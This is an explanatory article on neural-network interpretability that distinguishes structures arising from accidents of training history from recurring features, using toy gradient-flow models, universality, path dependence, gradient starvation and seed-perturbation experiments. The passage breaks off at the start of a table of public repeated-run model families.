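# Accidents of training history in neural networks, and how to tell them from features that recur

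## What counts as an accident of training history

An accident of training history is a structure inside a trained neural network that formed because of some detail of how training went, and that an equally good network could lack. The idea comes up mostly in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers in this field usually study one network, find a structure in it, such as a neuron that responds to French text, and want to draw conclusions about similar networks. Whether the finding generalizes depends on how the structure formed.

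### Training, seeds and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. The weights are random before training, and these random values are the network's initialisation.

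Training repeats one small operation many times. A program takes a batch of examples from the training data, runs the network on them and computes the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. It then computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on this batch

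The learning rate sets the size of each step. The full rule for updating the weights is called the optimiser, and its plain form is stochastic gradient descent. Adam, a common variant, also keeps running averages of past gradients, so earlier batches still affect later steps. The batches come in random order. The final weights are the weights after the last step.

Each training step starts where the previous one ended, so anything early in the run can affect the result. Researchers save checkpoints, copies of the weights made during training, so that they can look back at earlier stages. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), for example, partly uses public GPT-2 models, which are networks that predict the next word of a text, with 117 million and 345 million weights. Each size was trained five times with different seeds. A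 seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly its starting weights and the order of its data. The analysis covers 19 checkpoints per run, from step 0, before any training, to step 400,000, and more than half of them fall in the first 2,000 steps.

An architecture and an optimisation procedure together define a probability distribution over final weights, and each training run is one sample from it. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses this as its formal starting point. Redrawing a factor means taking another sample with only that factor changed.

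### Features, circuits and unfamiliar inputs

Most of these structures are features and circuits. The essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a function of the input that gives a single number. In practice, this is either a single neuron or a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, called a direction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a stricter definition, under which a feature's activation must predict the presence of some concept and be causally relevant to it. The looser definition is more useful here because a feature that the network no longer uses would automatically fail the stricter one. A circuit is a connected part of the network that carries out one computation, with features or components as its nodes.

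Two networks can give the same answers on inputs like their training data and different answers on other inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. A network could therefore classify these strings correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. Strings of these two kinds are in-distribution, meaning like the training data. The string "())(" is out-of-distribution because it has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested, so the two rules give opposite answers. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy in-distribution, but on the out-of-distribution strings they fell into separate groups, with some counting brackets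 and others checking the nesting.

### The definition, and why it must name a factor

A structure in a trained network is an accident of one factor of its training if retraining with only that factor changed produces an equally good network that lacks the structure. The factor can be the starting weights, the order of the data, the content of the data, the optimiser, or an earlier training stage. If the structure turns up in nearly every such rerun, it is recurring structure with respect to that factor. Many cases will fall in between, and for those the share of reruns with a match, the reappearance rate, is more informative than either label.

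Whether a structure counts as an accident depends on what is varied between training runs. Suppose that every photograph of a horse in a training set carries the same photographer's watermark. A network trained on this set will probably contain a watermark detector whatever its seed, because the photographs are the same in every run. Ten reruns on the same data would make the detector look as robust as anything else in the network. Only changing the data can show that it is an accident. The example also shows that "equally good" has to be defined relative to a test set. The detector improves performance on the watermarked photographs, so the comparison has to use photographs without the mark.

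The same care applies when two existing networks differ. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of program code and found that some aspects of their circuits varied. It attributes the variation only to whatever distinguishes the two training runs, since corpus, course of training, architecture and initialisation could each be responsible. Separating these factors requires experiments that vary one at a time. For each setting of their networks, Li and colleagues did this by crossing five seeds for the starting weights with three for the order of the data.

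Even a design of this sort can be carried out incorrectly. *PolyPythias* (2025), a public collection of repeated training runs of language models, lists three runs at the 160-million-weight size that redraw only the order of the data and three that redraw only the starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports, from a check of the released checkpoints at steps 0 and 1, that the runs labelled as having new starting weights had the same starting weights and data order as the original model. Yet by the end of training they were about as far from it in weight space as the runs with a different data order. Anyone who trusted the label would have wrongly attributed these differences to the starting weights.

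### Recurring and being used

Whether a structure recurs is separate from whether the network uses it. Use is usually tested by ablation, which means disabling the structure and checking whether the outputs change. Networks use some recurring structures and not others, and the same is true of structures that don't recur.

Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to curved edges at a particular angle. These curve detectors recur across networks, and the networks use them. Olah and colleagues found them in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. In the model they studied most closely, later detectors for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors.

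A network can depend on a structure that another network lacks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects and name the resulting rearrangement, out of 120. The networks solve this by turning each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplying. Only a few kinds of matrix are suitable, and a network can use any selection of them. The study's main network used two of the six non-trivial kinds. Those two accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its outputs. Removing the rest did not raise the loss, while ablating the parts that carried the two kinds destroyed performance. But the kinds that a network used varied from seed to seed.

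The reverse case, a structure that keeps forming although the network does not need it, is the subject of an example that Naomi Saphra, a researcher on the training of language models, gave in a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Image classifiers develop neurons that fire strongly for one class only, such as cats. It is natural to assume that the classifier depends on them. But when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved. (Strictly, this shows that a good network can do without the neurons. A finished network that has them may still route some of its work through them.)

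Finally, some traces neither recur nor matter to the task. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes pairs of small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. In each pair, one network first learned task A and the other task B, and then both trained on task C for 30,000 passes. Afterwards, the properties of the weights that affect the loss had converged to the same values in both networks, but those that don't affect it still differed according to the first task.

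"Used" also needs a qualifier, because a network may use a rule on some inputs but not others. Some of Li and colleagues' bracket networks contained a crude rule that had no detectable effect on in-distribution inputs but determined the answers on out-of-distribution ones.

### Saphra's case against reading only the final weights

Saphra had made the general argument in 2023 in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. The title is her name for methods that look only at the finished network and ignore how it developed. She compares them to natural history before Darwin. Europeans who saw a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick thought the bird was being hospitable, and nothing in the scene contradicted them. Only the evolutionary history showed that the bird was being tricked. She argues that researchers who find a tidy pattern in final weights and infer its purpose are in the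 same position, because they can't tell whether their appealing explanation is correct.

She lists four ways in which a structure can arise without being what it seems, each with a biological parallel. It may be a leftover that has lost its earlier function, like the human tailbone. One structure may have to develop before another, as simple light sensing had to come before the complex eye. Two properties may compete, as when an animal's sense of smell becomes so keen that its eyesight declines. Or the structure may be a side effect that never had a function, which is how she describes junk DNA. Leftovers are especially plausible in language models because early and late training differ so much. The models first behave like tables of short word sequences, and linguistic patterns appear later.

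Saphra doubts that ablation can settle whether a structure is a leftover from training. An intervention puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, and erratic behaviour in such a state proves little. Saphra's follow-up, *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg*, describes two specific errors. The rest of the network may have adapted to the presence of a leftover, so that removing it does damage even though the computation no longer needs it. Or a structure may be idle at the end of training and seem unimportant, even though the network could not have reached its solution without it.

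Saphra's worked case concerns masked language models, which fill in blanked-out words. Some of their attention heads (components that pass information between words) specialise in a grammatical relation, such as that of a verb to its object. Pruning these heads from finished models hurt performance more than pruning others. But across 25 independently trained models, the strength of the specialisation showed no significant correlation with either loss or grammatical ability. During training, the specialisation appeared abruptly at around step 20,000, and grammatical ability jumped just afterwards. When Saphra and her co-authors suppressed the specialisation throughout training, grammatical ability stayed poor. This is good evidence that the ability depends on the specialisation. Comparing finished models did not reveal this, perhaps because chance variation between seeds was too small to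 show an effect.

In the 2023 essay, Saphra acknowledges that watching training cannot answer every question and that causal claims need interventions. Some claims can be established from the finished network alone, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of some property or that some information is accessible in the network. Saphra also describes nearly relying too heavily on finished models in her own work. She and her colleagues had found that text classifiers trained with different seeds formed clusters that generalised differently. One cluster might simply have consisted of slower runs that were on their way to joining the other. Checkpoints showed that some models did move to the better cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it. She recommends applying whatever analysis one has to several checkpoints as well as the last.

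In the interview with Quanta Magazine, she restates the position as a difference between asking how a model works and asking why it works that way. She adds that chance can also be useful as evidence. If a structure and a behaviour go together across many random initializations, with everything else controlled, the link between them is probably real, which is a much stronger claim than one model can support. Her argument shows that explanations based on final weights can be wrong, but it rests on a handful of cases and an analogy, so it doesn't establish how often they are.

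### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process, and describes two extremes. Under maximum path dependence, the circuits that form early differ from run to run, are never deleted, and still do their part of the task in the final model. Predicting the outcome requires reasoning through the order in which things are learned. Under minimum path dependence, that order makes no difference. Training often destroys circuits and replaces them with better ones, and all runs produce much the same model.

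Mechanisms have been proposed both for why the effects of training history might persist and for why they might disappear. They could persist because a task can be divided up in several stable ways, and a network that has settled into one stays there. An early feature can also keep alternatives from forming, because once it handles part of the task, the loss on that part is low and little gradient is left to build them. And some computations need a long chain of parts that are useless individually, so training finds them only if it happens to follow the right path. The effects could disappear because a late, sudden reorganisation wipes out early circuits, because the task admits only one good solution, or because so many low-loss paths connect apparently different solutions that no network stays stuck in a poor one.

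Hebbar and Hubinger remained mostly agnostic about which picture is closer to the truth. Their most useful contribution here is probably the distinction they draw near the end between how well the middle of a run predicts its final model (consistency over time) and how well a different run predicts it (consistency between runs). The terms "high" and "low" path dependence imply that where one kind of consistency is strong, the other is weak. They doubted that this had to be so but left the question open. A circuit that forms early in every run and then stays would be consistent in both ways, so neither extreme describes it.

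A reader objected to treating machine learning as a whole as either path-dependent or not. The reader wrote that some training processes are clearly path-dependent, such as reinforcement learning, where different seeds often give quite different results. Low path dependence is much harder to prove, the reader added, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. The reader suggested asking about a particular training process instead, which would be more precise and would make the degree of path dependence something one can choose. The authors agreed.

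In another exchange under the same post, two commenters disagreed about path dependence without naming the factor that varied. The first expected basically no path dependence in most current architectures, because results replicate so well. The second described a toy network that trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights and then without it. The network ended with a different boundary between its classes, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. The first replied that he would not call this path dependence, because the path hardly matters across the runs that the training process itself produces. Both can be right if the boundary recurs across seeds but is an accident of the early training stage.

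### The universality hypothesis

The opposing expectation is that networks mostly converge. Olah and colleagues wrote: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They deliberately stated this speculative claim strongly, and they called their evidence anecdotal. If the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up each new network's features in it. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) adds that if the internal structure of trained networks mainly reflects the structure of their data, studying networks may ultimately mean studying the data and the processes that generated it.

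Later writers split the claim in two. Chughtai and colleagues define strong universality as the same features and circuits arising in all models trained in similar ways, and weak universality as common principles that each model implements somewhat arbitrarily. As they note, their rearrangement networks fit the weak form and count against the strong one. Barez and colleagues also distinguish convergence in the algorithm from convergence in the internal representation.

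Whether a structure counts as an accident depends on the level of description. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that circuits for modular addition (clock arithmetic) that earlier researchers had classed as disjoint share one geometry when described suitably. Researchers who call a structure an accident should therefore state how finely they looked, because "this neuron", "this selection of matrices" and "multiplication by matrices" can get three different answers in the same set of runs.

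### The order of work

A researcher who has found a structure in a trained network first reruns training with one named factor changed, enough times to estimate how often the structure recurs. Because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, the counterpart in a new network will not sit at the same neuron, so the researcher needs a criterion for what counts as the same structure. The researcher then uses checkpoints to find out when the structure formed and whether the function it supposedly serves appeared at the same time. Finally, the researcher tests the network's behaviour with the structure intact and with it silenced, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

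Researchers vary the training history to find out which part of it is responsible. A common design, which Barez and colleagues describe, starts several training runs from a single checkpoint and varies one thing between them. More training on the same final task does not reliably remove the effects of earlier training. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), the internal representations still carried information about the earlier order of training after the final training conditions had become identical.

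For many of the models people most want to understand, outsiders can do none of this. Companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, as Saphra told Quanta Magazine, and outsiders see more than one training run of a large model even less often. They can only study the traces in the finished weights, with less certainty about where those traces came from.

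## How a chance difference becomes lasting structure

Traces of a network's random starting weights can survive many thousands of training steps. A model with only two weights shows how, and it is small enough to solve by hand.

### Two inputs that always agree

The model below is an invented example and comes from no published study. It receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and has two weights, u1 and u2:

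prediction = u1²x1 + u2²x2

The inputs could stand for the horse and the watermark in the photographs described earlier, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. In training the two always appear together, so x1 = x2 = 1, and the correct answer is always 1. Any weights with u1² + u2² = 1 fit these data perfectly, so the data don't determine how much the network relies on each input.

Let e = 1 − u1² − u2² be the error, and let the loss be ½e². The gradient of the loss is then −2e·u1 for the first weight and −2e·u2 for the second. Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient. With very small steps this becomes a continuous movement, known as gradient flow:

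rate of change of u1 = 2e × u1

rate of change of u2 = 2e × u2

Each weight grows in proportion to its own size, and the factor 2e is the same for both. The two weights therefore grow by the same percentage over any stretch of training, so the ratio u1/u2 never changes.

Suppose the random start is u1 = 0.03 and u2 = 0.01. The ratio stays at 3, so u1² is always nine times u2². Training ends when the two squares add up to 1, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the starting weights swaps the shares. Both networks have zero training loss, but on the new input (1, 0), a horse without a watermark, the first outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1. A difference of 0.02 between two starting weights has become a difference of 0.8 in the output. Further training on the same data can't correct it, because both gradients contain the factor e, which is now zero.

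Ordinary gradient descent takes finite steps, but it still preserves the ratio because a step with learning rate η multiplies both weights by 1 + 2ηe. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a fixed percentage at each step, also preserves the ratio, although the total then settles slightly below 1.

The choice of optimiser matters more, because the same starting weights can lead to a large lasting difference under one optimiser and almost none under another. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so small and large weights tend to move by similar amounts. If the amounts were exactly equal, training would preserve the difference u1 − u2 instead of the ratio, and the shares would end near 0.51 and 0.49.

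Replacing the squares with cubes makes the outcome far more lopsided. The prediction is now u1³x1 + u2³x2, the error is e = 1 − u1³ − u2³, and each weight changes at the rate 3e × u². Percentage growth now increases with a weight's size, so the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller one grows. The end point can be found from 1/u, which changes at the rate −(3e × u²)/u² = −3e for both weights. The difference 1/u2 − 1/u1 therefore keeps its starting value of 100 − 33.3 = 66.7. At the end u1 is almost exactly 1, so 1/u2 is about 67.7 and u2 is about 0.0148. Its cube, the second input's share, is about 0.000003.

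In this version, starting weights of 0.0101 and 0.01, a lead of 1%, end as shares of about 0.88 and 0.12. With squares, the same lead gives shares of 0.505 and 0.495.

The power in these formulas corresponds to network depth. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) analysed a close relative of the squared model in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. They showed that it is equivalent to a two-layer network in which every input has its own path, provided the two weights on each path start with the same magnitude. Higher powers correspond to deeper networks of the same kind. Real networks have interwoven paths, so the exact numbers don't apply to them.

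By one of their theorems, as the starting weights shrink towards zero, training finds the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, whatever the relative sizes of those weights. In the example, every split has the same sum, 1, so the relative sizes still determine which split training finds. Their full formula makes the shares proportional to the squares of the starting weights at every scale, which again gives 0.9 and 0.1.

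A similar tie occurs in networks that learn modular addition. Each neuron can specialise in any of several frequencies, each a wave that repeats a different number of times around the clock. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that if all frequencies start at the same strength and the neurons don't interact, the order of the frequencies by strength within a neuron stays fixed throughout gradient flow. The winner is the frequency with the smallest initial phase difference, meaning the one whose waves start least out of step. The outcome therefore depends on a random initial angle rather than a random initial size, as in the two-weight model.

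### The race between features

Usually one feature is easier to learn than another, which reduces the influence of the starting weights. The two-weight model shows this if the first input carries a stronger signal, with the value 2 whenever the second has the value 1. The weights then grow at the rates 4e × u1 and 2e × u2, so u1 quadruples in the time u2 takes to double.

If the stronger input has the smaller starting weight, u1 = 0.01 against u2 = 0.03, it still supplies 94% of the answer on the training data by the end of training. With the starting weights swapped, it supplies 99.8%. The network relies mainly on the stronger input in both cases, so rerunning training with many seeds would produce this reliance nearly every time. The reliance is therefore recurring structure with respect to the starting weights, even though the same kind of growth produced it.

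The faster feature dominates more when the starting weights are smaller. The stronger input supplies only 53% of the answer if both weights start ten times larger, at 0.1 and 0.3, but 99% if they start ten times smaller, at 0.001 and 0.003. Small weights have further to grow, so the faster feature has more time to overcome a smaller starting weight.

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied such a race in a larger system. Their networks route input from one of several sources to one of several destinations. A network can fit the training data either with a dedicated pathway for each combination of source and destination or with a middle layer that all combinations share. The weights in the shared layer receive a gradient from every combination, so they learn faster, and the most widely shared pathway comes to dominate.

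Which solution a network learns affects its behaviour, because only a network with a shared layer can handle combinations that were absent from training. In simulations with ten sources and ten destinations, networks reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the combinations. A similar threshold appeared when Saxe and his co-authors trained networks on real images. Each source altered the images differently, for example by rotating them, and each destination altered the target outputs differently, for example by rearranging them.

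The scale of the starting weights mattered here too. Networks at every scale learned the trained combinations, but only those with small starting weights could handle the untrained ones. With large starting weights, a network can fit its data without changing its internal representations much, because its random connections already provide enough usable features. Each source then keeps its own random representation. The theory covers simplified networks in which the researchers specify by hand which pathways are open for each input, so it explains why a faster pathway dominates but doesn't predict which pathways an ordinary network will form.

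Woodworth and colleagues describe the same two regimes. When the starting weights are very large, the solution their model reaches depends on the relative sizes of those weights, so the particular random draw affects the result even without a tie. In their experiments with deeper, nonlinear networks, standard initialisations fell at the edge between the regimes, so neither limit safely describes an ordinary network. For classifiers, the length of training also matters. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), training that continued forever would reach the same solution as training from small weights, whatever the size of the starting weights.

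### How an early feature blocks its rivals

In the two-weight model, both weights learn from the same error e. As the larger weight grows, e shrinks, and the smaller weight loses the signal that would have made it grow. In the version with cubes, the second weight could also have solved the task, but it moved only from 0.01 to 0.0148 because the first weight solved it sooner.

This effect is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with a network of 500 hidden units trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the points were arranged so that both coordinates were needed, the network used both. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the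 classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several kinds of regularisation, a different architecture and a switch to Adam all failed to make it learn the more complex boundary.

In that demonstration, the data determine which feature the network learns first, so it should neglect the vertical coordinate whatever the seed. Chance differences in the starting weights decide which feature is starved only when the competing features are about equally easy to learn. Because the mechanism is the same in both cases, finding that a network ignores a useful feature does not show whether chance was responsible.

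Individual neurons can also stop learning. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a ReLU neuron's summed input is negative for every training example, the neuron always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then have no effect on the loss, so their gradient is zero and they keep the values they had when the neuron became inactive. *SingularClip* (2026) notes that such neurons become more common during training when the data keep changing.

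A silent neuron can become active again if earlier layers keep learning and their changing outputs push its sum above zero. Weight decay doesn't help directly if it shrinks the neuron's incoming weights and constant term by the same percentage, because a negative sum stays negative. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes a penalty that can revive some silent neurons because it acts on the weights without passing through the ReLU. It pushes each neuron's weights away from the directions that other neurons already use, so a silent neuron's weights can change when those of active neurons do, though the change may not reactivate it.

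How long a neuron stays silent depends partly on its inputs. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so the next layer receives inputs whose average is well above zero. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) reports an earlier finding that this offset predicts the share of neurons that are silent at the start, and that those neurons recover slowly when the offset is large. It also cites evidence that the number of silent neurons poorly predicts how much a network's ability to learn has declined, so this number is weak evidence that early training has permanently limited a network.

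### Quantities that training preserves

Starting weights can also leave a trace that no input will reveal. Take another invented model, this time with a single input and two weights in a row:

prediction = w1 × w2 × x

The training input and target are both 1, so the product w1w2 has to become 1. Gradient flow changes w1 at the rate e × w2 and w2 at the rate e × w1, where e = 1 − w1w2 is the error. By the chain rule, w1² and w2² both change at the rate 2e × w1w2, so their difference, w1² − w2², keeps its starting value.

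Starting weights of (2, 0) have squares that differ by 4, so training ends at about (2.06, 0.49), the only positive weights with that difference and a product of 1. Starting weights of (0.1, 0.1) have squares that differ by 0, so training ends at (1, 1). The two trained networks give identical answers to every input, but their final weights still depend on where they started.

The imbalance does affect how quickly the networks adapt if training resumes with a new target. The product w1w2 changes at the rate e × (w1² + w2²). The sum of squares is 4.47 in the first network and 2 in the second, so the first begins to adapt more than twice as fast. A trace that doesn't affect a network's present behaviour can therefore still affect how it responds to further training.

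The preserved difference comes from a symmetry in the model, which makes the same prediction when w1 is doubled and w2 is halved. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) proves that under gradient flow such symmetries produce preserved quantities, much as symmetries in physics produce conservation laws. For a ReLU neuron, the preserved quantity is the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and its constant term, minus the same sum for its outgoing weights. For weights feeding into a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the sum of the weights is preserved. For weights followed by batch normalisation, which rescales a neuron's input to a standard range, their overall length is preserved.

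These laws follow from the architecture and hold for any data, whereas the fixed ratio in the first example lasts only as long as the two inputs always agree. A few photographs of horses without watermarks would begin to change it.

Weight decay has opposite effects on the two examples. With a decay rate λ, both w1² and w2² acquire an extra shrinkage proportional to their size, so their difference after time t is

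w1² − w2² = starting difference × e^(−2λt)

where the e in e^(−2λt) is the mathematical constant 2.718. The imbalance fades exponentially, whereas the ratio u1/u2 in the first example does not fade at all. Weight decay thus removes the harmless trace and leaves the one that changes answers on unfamiliar inputs.

The fading can be slow. In one training run, Kunin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.0001. At those settings, the starting difference would halve about every 35,000 steps.

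Steps of finite size also change the preserved quantities. In the small model, each step multiplies w1² − w2² by 1 − (ηe)², a reduction of 1% when the learning rate is 0.1 and the error is 1. In larger networks, the quantities can rise or fall, depending on whether the incoming or the outgoing weights have the larger gradients. Kunin and colleagues derived a formula that combines this effect with weight decay and tested it on VGG-16, an image classifier, during 100 passes through its training data. The predictions matched the measured values almost perfectly. In one version of the network, the formula describes 12,751 separate combinations of weights. It does not cover most of the network's millions of weights, so separate experiments are needed to measure how much of the initialisation survives training overall.

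### When the choice is made

In the two-weight model, a small push changes the outcome much more at the start of training than at the end. Adding 0.02 to u2 at the start, when it is 0.01, makes the two weights equal, so each ends with a share of 0.5. Adding 0.02 at the end, when u2 has grown to 0.316, changes the final shares only from 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.89 and 0.11. This suggests a way to find out when a real network settles on one solution. Researchers can copy the network partway through training, make the copies differ slightly, and measure how different they are when training ends.

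Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced this branching design. They trained an image classifier for a chosen number of steps and made two copies. Each copy then finished training with its own data order and its own random alterations to the images, such as shifts and flips. To compare the results, they moved in a straight line from the weights of one finished network to those of the other and measured the error of the networks along the way. The loss barrier, or error barrier when the measure is the error rate, is

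barrier = highest value on the line − average value at the two ends

We can calculate the barrier in both examples above. One network has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other has shares of 0.1 and 0.9. Both have zero loss, but the network halfway between their weights predicts 0.8 instead of 1, so the barrier is 0.02. With cubes, the halfway network predicts only 0.26, and the barrier is 0.27, more than half the loss of an untrained model. But the networks with weights (2.06, 0.49) and (1, 1) also have a barrier of about 0.009 between them, even though they compute exactly the same function. A barrier shows that two networks lie in different low-loss regions of weight space, often called basins, but it doesn't prove that they behave differently.

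Frankle and colleagues counted a network as stable when the barrier was below 2 percentage points of error. A small network for handwritten digits was stable from the first step. For all the larger ones, copies made at the first step ended up so far apart that the networks between them did no better than random guessing. But these larger networks still became stable early in training. ResNet-20 and VGG-16, trained on small photographs, took 3% and 1.5% of training, and ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, took 20% and 16%.

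Copies made later have less time left to drift apart, which could have produced this pattern by itself. To check, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every copy a full-length training run no matter when it was made. The results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. The barrier has since become a standard tool in research on combining networks by averaging their weights, as the survey *Model Merging* (2026) describes.

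In this design the copies see the data in different orders for the rest of training, so it can't show how small a difference would have been enough. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, therefore trained two copies on the same images in the same order with the same alterations, on hardware set to give exactly repeatable results. Without a disturbance, the copies remained identical to the last digit. The researchers then changed the weights of one copy once, at a chosen step, and let both finish training.

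They disturbed the weights either with an extra training step on a random batch, scaled to the desired size, or with random noise in all directions. They expressed the size of each disturbance as a percentage of the overall size of the network's starting weights. At the end they measured the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, the loss barrier, and the similarity of the activations in the last block of layers. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs in their activations, and converted the score into an angle that is zero for a perfect match.

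For ResNet-20, a disturbance of 0.01% at the start of training reliably led to a large barrier. Changing a single weight was enough, even by an amount well below the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training (step 125 of 25,000). Halfway through, only very large disturbances, of about 10%, produced a barrier. The direction of the disturbance made little difference at the start of training, but it mattered later.

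These times are earlier than the 3% that Frankle and colleagues found for the same architecture because a single tiny push disturbs training much less than using different data for the rest of the run. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that their method gives smaller barriers than the original one.

The two copies might have learned the same features but stored them in different neurons. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching the neurons and measuring the barrier again, and the barrier did not shrink. They acknowledge that a better matching might exist. The similarity measure, which doesn't depend on how the neurons are numbered, also showed larger differences after earlier and larger disturbances. Together these results make it likely that the networks really differ internally, although test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%.

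Networks were less sensitive when they were wider and shallower, or when the learning rate rose more gradually at the start of training. Combining the two changes helped further, but disturbances at the first step still produced barriers. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear. The main text reports that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but the appendix reports the opposite for both.

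The two-weight model explains why early differences can matter more, but it does not fully account for these experiments. The model's weights grow exponentially while the error is large. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the distance between their copies and in the barrier, but did not find it in either.

Stability of this kind also describes the whole network, and a network can settle into one region of weight space long before a particular feature develops. In the masked language models that Saphra studied, the grammatical specialisation appeared only around step 20,000. Two networks in the same region can still give different answers to individual examples, so chance can have an effect even when the barrier between them is zero.

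A disturbance can leave a smaller barrier when training starts from an already trained network. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on one set of photographs and then continued on another, a procedure called fine-tuning. When fine-tuning began from late checkpoints, disturbances of up to 1% left barriers of almost zero. The copies still ended far apart in weight space. In one comparison, the distance was about 39 after the smallest disturbance and 40 after one a thousand times larger, with no measurable barrier in either case. Distance between weights is therefore a poor substitute for the other measures. Kwok and colleagues also found little or no relation between distance and barrier in fine-tuned language models.

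More initial training did not always make later training more stable. When BERT, a masked language model, was fine-tuned on two tasks that involve judging whether one text answers or supports another, the largest barriers came from the checkpoint with the most initial training. A language model with about a billion weights also became less stable after longer initial training.

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports a similar period of sensitivity in the initial training of language models. A disturbance of 0.00001 at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question. From step 4,000 onwards, the same disturbance changed none. Accuracy was 56.0% with and without the early disturbance, so 14 answers must have changed from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, a difference in behaviour that the scores don't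 show. But 56% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give, and a model that is close to guessing on many questions can change its answers after a very slight disturbance. The result shows that small differences can change individual predictions, but not whether the two models had learned different features.

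## Rerunning the training: what to vary and how many runs to compare

The evidence that rerunning training gives about a structure depends on which factor the researcher changes, how many times they repeat the training, and how reliably their search finds the structure when it is present.

### Changing one factor at a time

Before re-randomizing one factor, the researcher fixes everything else that could affect training: the code and software versions, the hardware, the data, and settings such as the learning rate.

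Varying the starting weights and the order of the data independently requires a separate seed for each. Many training programs use one seed and take all their random numbers from a single sequence, so a new seed changes both. In such a program, even making a layer slightly wider can change the order of the data, because the extra weights use up more random numbers, which changes every later draw. Other random choices, such as how to crop each training image, also need their own seeds. Comparing the runs' weights at step 0 and their first few batches confirms that only the intended factor has changed. This check would have exposed the mislabelled runs in *PolyPythias* before anyone used them.

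If the researcher draws new starting weights but keeps the old data order, a structure that appears in every new network may still depend on that order. Likewise, a structure that recurs when only the data order changes may be an accident of the starting weights. For example, a neuron that happens to start out close to a useful detector may turn into that detector in every run.

Changing the starting weights and data order together is the best way to estimate how often the structure would appear in someone else's run of the same training process, but it can't show which factor is responsible. A crossed design like that of Li and colleagues, which combines every set of starting weights with every data order, can separate the two. It can also reveal structures that need a particular combination of starting weights and early batches. However, the number of runs grows quickly, and theirs required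 15 for every setting. None of these designs can expose an accident of the data's content, such as the watermark detector.

In language models, a new data seed may change more than the order of the training data. The program behind *PolyPythias* shuffles whole documents and then packs them into fixed-length sequences, so a different seed changes which documents share a sequence as well as when the model sees them. *PolyPythias* calls this factor "batch composition" for that reason.

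Hardware limits how small a difference such experiments can explain. Computers round sums, so the order of addition matters. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The chips that train neural networks split large sums into parts, which may finish in a different order each time. Two runs with identical seeds can therefore differ in the last digit after a single step, and Kwok and colleagues found that even smaller differences early in training can grow into large ones. Experimenters can either use settings that force exactly repeatable results or include a few reruns with no deliberate changes. If the structure disappears as often in these reruns as in runs with new starting weights, the experiment gives no reason to attribute its disappearance to the starting weights in particular.

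### Public families of repeated runs

Repeated training is expensive, but some groups have released whole families of runs. The counts below come from *PolyPythias*.

| Family | Type of model | Runs | Checkpoints during training |
|---|---|---|---|
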